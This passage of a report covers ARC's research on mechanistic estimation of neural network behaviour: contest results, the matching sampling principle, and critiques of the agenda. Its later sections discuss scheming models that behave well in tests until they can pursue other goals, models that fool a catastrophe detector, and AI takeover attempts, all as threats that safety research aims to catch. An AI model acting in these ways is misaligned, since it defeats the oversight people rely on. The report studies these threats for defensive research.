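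Wu and colleagues also tested rare events. They took a network of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a small probability. They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with sampling, using N = 5,695 samples to roughly match the amount of computation. Once the probability falls below 1/N, sampling does worse than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about one in 570,000. It beat sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

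Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a developer can also use it for training. In a small trial of what the researchers call mechanistic distillation, they trained an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, both with four hidden layers. At each step they adjusted the smaller network to reduce its estimated error, without running either network on examples. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with about the same computation per step, possibly because the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns and the method has good guarantees only for random weights. According to Wu and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Fischer and colleagues had already applied this idea, using only means and covariances to train small models on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits.

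These results are for networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to find, and for Gaussian inputs, whose distribution has a simple formula. Real language models take text as input, and nobody has such a formula for text. The 2024 test used trained models, and there the method that presumed independence did worse than importance sampling. The 2026 rare-event result is much stronger, but it comes from a much easier setting.

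### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the competition company AIcrowd opened a contest in May 2026 to improve on these algorithms, especially for deeper networks. Entrants wrote a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average output of each neuron in its last layer over Gaussian inputs. Every program had the same computing budget. AIcrowd explains that the score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum set for that share, so methods that used less compute got some credit.

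ARC's estimation challenge allowed any method, including sampling, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the organizers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling altogether.

Phase 1 began on June 18 with networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, four times as deep as in the warm-up round. The budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), Phase 1 had $50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 had another $100,000. Most of the money was for the best scores, but $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 were set aside for contributions to the algorithms.

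The leading methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Several of the best published entries used the fact that doubling the input to these networks doubles the output. The effect of an input's length therefore has an exact formula, and only its direction needs testing. These entries tested a fixed set of about 66,000 directions, spread very evenly by a mathematical construction, instead of choosing directions at random. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that such a set scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling.

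These entries learn about the network by running it on chosen inputs rather than random ones. Such methods are known as quasi-Monte Carlo, and ARC doesn't count them as mechanistic (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*). Many entries did use the weights to save work, for example by skipping neurons that were almost always off.

Cumulant propagation performed poorly at this depth. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries, includes one participant's measurements of ARC's method at K = 3. The error grew by a factor of 3.1 from 4 layers to 8, 7.9 from 8 to 16, and 11.8 from 16 to 32. At K = 4 and 32 layers, the program ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) reports spending most of the contest on the analytic approach before concluding that it was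 "the wrong branch" and switching to improved sampling.

Team Puffi submitted both a mechanistic entry and one of the best published sampling entries. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports a score of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the mechanistic program, a modified form of ARC's method with some constants fitted to example networks. Lower scores are better, and the team's sampling entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times lower. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), reports that on 30 new networks the mechanistic program cut the error of ARC's K = 3 method by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread directions. It also reports that the sampling entry used a cumulant calculation for the first nine layers to correct its final answer, which reduced its error by about 18%. At this depth, then, analyzing the weights was more useful as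 an aid to sampling than as a replacement for it.

The published entries may not represent the whole field, because many high-scoring teams kept their methods private. Two entries had scores far better than any published method could explain, and both disappeared from the leaderboard in the final public rescoring. The Phase 1 scores are also provisional, because when Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the entries on unseen networks and had not announced the winners.

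For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, with 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers, to make cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured limit on the error is right, this change alone lowers that limit by a factor of 512 at K = 3. Submissions closed on October 17, and a participant's forum post gives November 15 as the date for announcing the winners. The scores below come from the public leaderboard in September, before submissions closed.

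The result reversed on these networks. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a cumulant method at K = 3 that ranked about tenth and scored roughly 200 times better than sampling, including the sampling variants that had done well in Phase 1. ARC's published version would have needed 3.7 times the allowed budget at this size. 504aldo rearranged the calculation to avoid repeated work, compressed the information from earlier layers, and replaced most of the fourth-order cumulants with an approximation that took less computation. The approximation halved the error, though it relies on constants fitted to eight example networks. Anthropic's Claude wrote all of the code under 504aldo's direction, which is the kind of AI-assisted work ARC had hoped to test with the contest.

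The leading entries were slightly more accurate and used about 40% less computation. 504aldo does not know how they work, but suspects they represent the higher cumulants in an entirely different way.

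## What stands between these results and a trained model?

Every network in ARC's contest had random weights, but ARC's goal is to handle trained networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and trained networks are the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder. An estimator can do well on random networks without an explanation π, but for a trained network a good explanation has to exist and be possible to find.

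### Why explanations should exist

ARC expects explanations to exist because of the no-coincidence principle, a name that comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Under this principle, every sufficiently surprising mathematical or computational fact has a structural reason, which can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. ARC also expects the reason to be not much longer than the statement it explains.

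The principle allows for some coincidences. Ten bits can describe 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen. ARC looks for a reason only when coincidences are much more common than that.

Nobody has proved the principle. Christiano (2026) argues for it from experience in *Returning to ARC*. When a computational experiment has a surprising result, such as simulated billiard balls collecting on one side of the table, people have nearly always come to understand it well enough to predict the result by analysis. Neural networks are the main exception so far. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves simple math problems at a high rate, but nobody can work out that rate from its weights.

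### The matching sampling principle

In November 2025, ARC turned this belief into a more specific conjecture, the matching sampling principle (MSP). Let M be a network with weights θ and a random input x. In its simplest form, the MSP states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, that meet these conditions for any error tolerance ε:

- **Length:** π is at most a constant times as long as θ.
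- **Time:** G takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- **Error:** (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)].
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

Averaging 1/ε² random samples takes about the same time and has the same expected squared error, so the conjecture is that G can always do at least as well as sampling.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has 100 input bits. The presumption of independence gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a gap that about 10,000 samples would reveal. If the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit's structure must cause it. Perhaps several gates share inputs. Then π can contain a list of the resulting correlations, and G doesn't need to run the circuit. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 possible settings. Then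 π contains the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G tries all 1,024 settings.

With only 512 runs, G tries half the settings and uses 0.5 as the average for the rest. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. Because of cases like this, ARC aims only to match sampling in general, but it expects to do far better on networks with a lot of structure. For example, suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one disaster. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results.

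This simple form of the MSP has a loophole, because π could contain the average output and G could copy it. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network another input, a random context c, and asking G for the average output over x in that context. Nobody knows c when writing π, and there can be far too many contexts to list an answer for each. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]],

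where E_c is the average over contexts. ARC does not require accuracy in every context because c could encode any computer program, and π can't explain every program in advance.

An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the conjecture. A training algorithm T uses a string of random bits to produce the weights. The conjecture is that every T has a matching algorithm E that uses the same random bits to produce the explanation π and takes at most a constant times as long as T. E can follow training step by step and add to π as structure appears in the weights. The error condition now averages over training runs as well as contexts. If E takes as long as T, the total computation is twice that of training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

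### Results on trained networks

By November 2025, ARC had a partial result for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the output weights. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work for these networks, because training could produce output weights that make the ignored high-order cumulants the largest.

ARC instead approximates the value that reaches the output neuron by a polynomial in the inputs, and π contains the coefficients. They fit into π as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. G then has to sum an infinite series built from the coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, G can approximate the sum by brute force in the time allowed. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still working on a faster method.

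ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, presents fully trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, which they read one number at a time.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full, with an estimate that roughly matches sampling |
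| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no estimate that matches sampling |

With two numbers, the network only has to find the smaller one. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions and showed from the weights that the network is always right in four of them. In the other two, it effectively compares the numbers after multiplying them by factors that differ by about one part in 2¹¹. It therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal, on about one input in 13,000. Measuring such a low error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

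The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It invited other researchers to find a method that matches sampling on this network.

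In August 2026, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be "a huge milestone" and that no other interpretability approach seemed able to do it either. A commenter replied that a private tool had calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from the weights. ARC's challenge requires comparing a method's error with sampling's at equal compute, and the commenter's summary does not include that comparison.

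### Can anyone find the right explanations?

ARC has worried for years about the search for explanations. Its early post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names this search as the likely main technical risk because there is no simple reason to think it is feasible.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of its larger plans. In 2025 Matolcsi published three posts about the obstacles, and ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends the posts.

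Matolcsi worries most that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American politics, and its weights show only that it learned the pattern. Researchers therefore have to assume some facts without explaining them. But if they can assume any fact, they could also assume that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to. A scheming model, one that behaves well only until it can safely pursue other goals, would behave the same way in tests.

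A search for deeper explanations could run out of computing budget before it finds the scheming. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. The search might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory. Matolcsi knew of no good way to direct the search toward what matters.

Any such search needs a score for explanations. In June 2024 Hilton proposed one called surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip. The score adds the surprise of the facts used in the explanation to whatever surprise remains once one has the explanation. Lower totals are better. For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts:

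- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions
- about 22 bits for two coefficients that agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two regions
- almost nothing for the remaining surprise, because the calculation is nearly exact.

The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and it thinks 40 plausibly meets this standard. The same region-by-region method would fail on a deep network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

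The score also depends on prior expectations. Hilton's original example assumes that AND and OR gates are equally likely, so an OR gate adds one bit. Hilton acknowledged that this assumption was somewhat arbitrary and that ARC had not solved the problem. Surprise accounting doesn't seem to resolve Matolcsi's worry either, because explaining apples and the Moon by gravity could also lower the score.

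One defender of ARC's approach replied to Matolcsi that training already solves a similar problem. Nobody specifies which facts a network should memorize and which it should derive from others, so a search for an explanation, run alongside training, might make the same choices. Matolcsi answered that training only has to produce good performance, while the explanation also has to cover scheming that doesn't affect performance.

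Hilton agreed that the task was daunting, but thought a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if ARC's larger plans changed. Matolcsi replied that even this goal requires a way to handle unexplained facts. Hilton later agreed that any realistic safety application would require one, because the models that matter learn from real data. But Hilton still expected the problem to become easier once researchers had a working notion of explanation.

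In 2026 ARC replied more boldly, and it now holds that every fact about a pure computation has an explanation. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, an estimator should be able to deduce that figure more accurately than one could by spending the same amount of computation on playing games. ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviors to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, a single explanation of about that size would cover everything the network has learned. The estimator would handle the remaining unstructured details by running for longer.

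Under this plan, only facts about the data can go unexplained, and ARC wants them to be as simple as possible, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would have to follow from simpler facts. ARC admits that this makes the agenda more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC now has to explain everything a network has learned, which it could not yet do for a network with 432 parameters.

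### One notion of explanation for everything

In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls having no answer when outsiders would ask what kind of object a heuristic argument is and what it means for one to explain a behavior. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC, doubted that a single answer would work for all neural networks.

In a comment on ARC's October 2024 research overview, Vaintrob agreed that it is useful to ask which parts of a network can be treated as independent, but objected that ARC had based its entire plan on this idea without results to justify it. Vaintrob compared this to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from simple grid-based programs called cellular automata. Networks may instead need different concepts for different phenomena, which researchers would develop by studying real examples. For instance, nobody at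 ARC had proposed an independence assumption that would describe how an image network represents the random texture of a cat's fur.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and did not claim to rebut it fully. He conceded that ARC had focused too much on one formalism, but defended the search for a mathematical account because existing interpretability methods had rarely beaten simpler baselines at practical tasks. Vaintrob thought practical performance was the wrong test, since by that standard relativity would have counted as unproductive until the atomic bomb.

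Vaintrob had thought that a theory combining logic and statistics made no sense, but later, after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, came to see the no-coincidence principle as a reason to want one. A circuit might always output 0 because it checks cases of a true theorem, and explaining this takes a proof. Another might output mostly 1s because its last layer has more OR gates than AND gates, and explaining this takes a statistical argument. A full account of surprising circuits would need both. Vaintrob still thought that ARC lacked exciting enough results and that the most general versions of its idea would run into limits from logic and cryptography.

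The MSP partly answers Vaintrob because it sets a standard for accuracy and compute without requiring a particular formalism. But it is still very general, and ARC points out that it would imply that a single estimator works for every program with a time limit, given the right explanation for each.

### Weights that hide their structure

Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, then in the worst case no feasible study of the finished network would reveal more than running it does.

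ARC proposes to address this by recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights during training, as in the "train and explain" version of the MSP. This would require access to the training run, so an outside inspector with only the finished weights would still have the problem.

It is also unclear how to write down the structure. Winer says ARC's best guess is some form of compression. The game-playing network AlphaZero was trained without human games, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. That description is very short but takes enormous computation to use. An explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before. Winer says that ARC does not fully understand any nontrivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

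### Real inputs and real catastrophes

The MSP assumes a known input distribution, but the distribution of real text is unknown. As Winer notes, the only way to learn how often people ask for homework help is to measure it. ARC is willing to rely on samples of the world's data because nothing has shaped that data to fool people. It still wants to analyze the network itself mechanistically, because training may have shaped its weights to deceive.

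In a simple case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown center. One can estimate the center from samples, then calculate the network's average output over the whole curve. This uses the samples more efficiently than running the network on each one. For text or images, a generative network could turn random noise into realistic inputs, and ARC could analyze both networks together. But the generative network would have learned from real data, so ARC would have to explain that learning too. Winer reports that ARC has spent very little time on these problems.

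ARC also needs a definition of catastrophe that a computer can apply. It proposes a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI models that investigate each output at length. An estimator would then calculate how often the detector reports a catastrophe. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the underlying question of what the model should be aligned to.

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a commenter objected that nothing in a model's weights determines which outcomes people would find acceptable. In reply to another reader, Christiano suggested using the estimator to find the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. The estimate should rise sharply when a model begins a takeover attempt, but only if an investigation would uncover the attempt. To cover attempts that an investigation would miss, ARC would have to define what it means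 for the diamond to be in the vault, not just what people observe. Christiano has ideas about this but calls them "far from a complete story".

### The missing account of anomaly detection

A sufficiently clever model could also fool the catastrophe detector. To address this, ARC proposes applying mechanistic anomaly detection to the outputs that pass the detector. In an early post on explaining model behaviors, ARC was optimistic about this step and expected significant progress within six months.

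In June 2026, Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that no one at ARC seemed able to explain how it would work. Many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic, but they have mostly set it aside while they study why models perform well in training. Winer lists anomaly detection as optional, but without it ARC would need another way to deal with a model that can fool its detector. In an August post, Christiano defends this order of work, arguing that finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck.

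In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted much of its effort away from trying to understand networks completely and toward work likely to improve safety within 18 months.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. The hopeful argument is that mathematicians have both discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the method that trains networks, discovers far more complicated phenomena, so perhaps it can find their explanations too.

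Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to automatically and efficiently explain models trained on real data, and to answer questions about their behavior that sampling cannot. Matolcsi recalled that ARC's researchers used to put the chance of success at 10–20%. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including smaller benefits, might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months (between February and August 2027).
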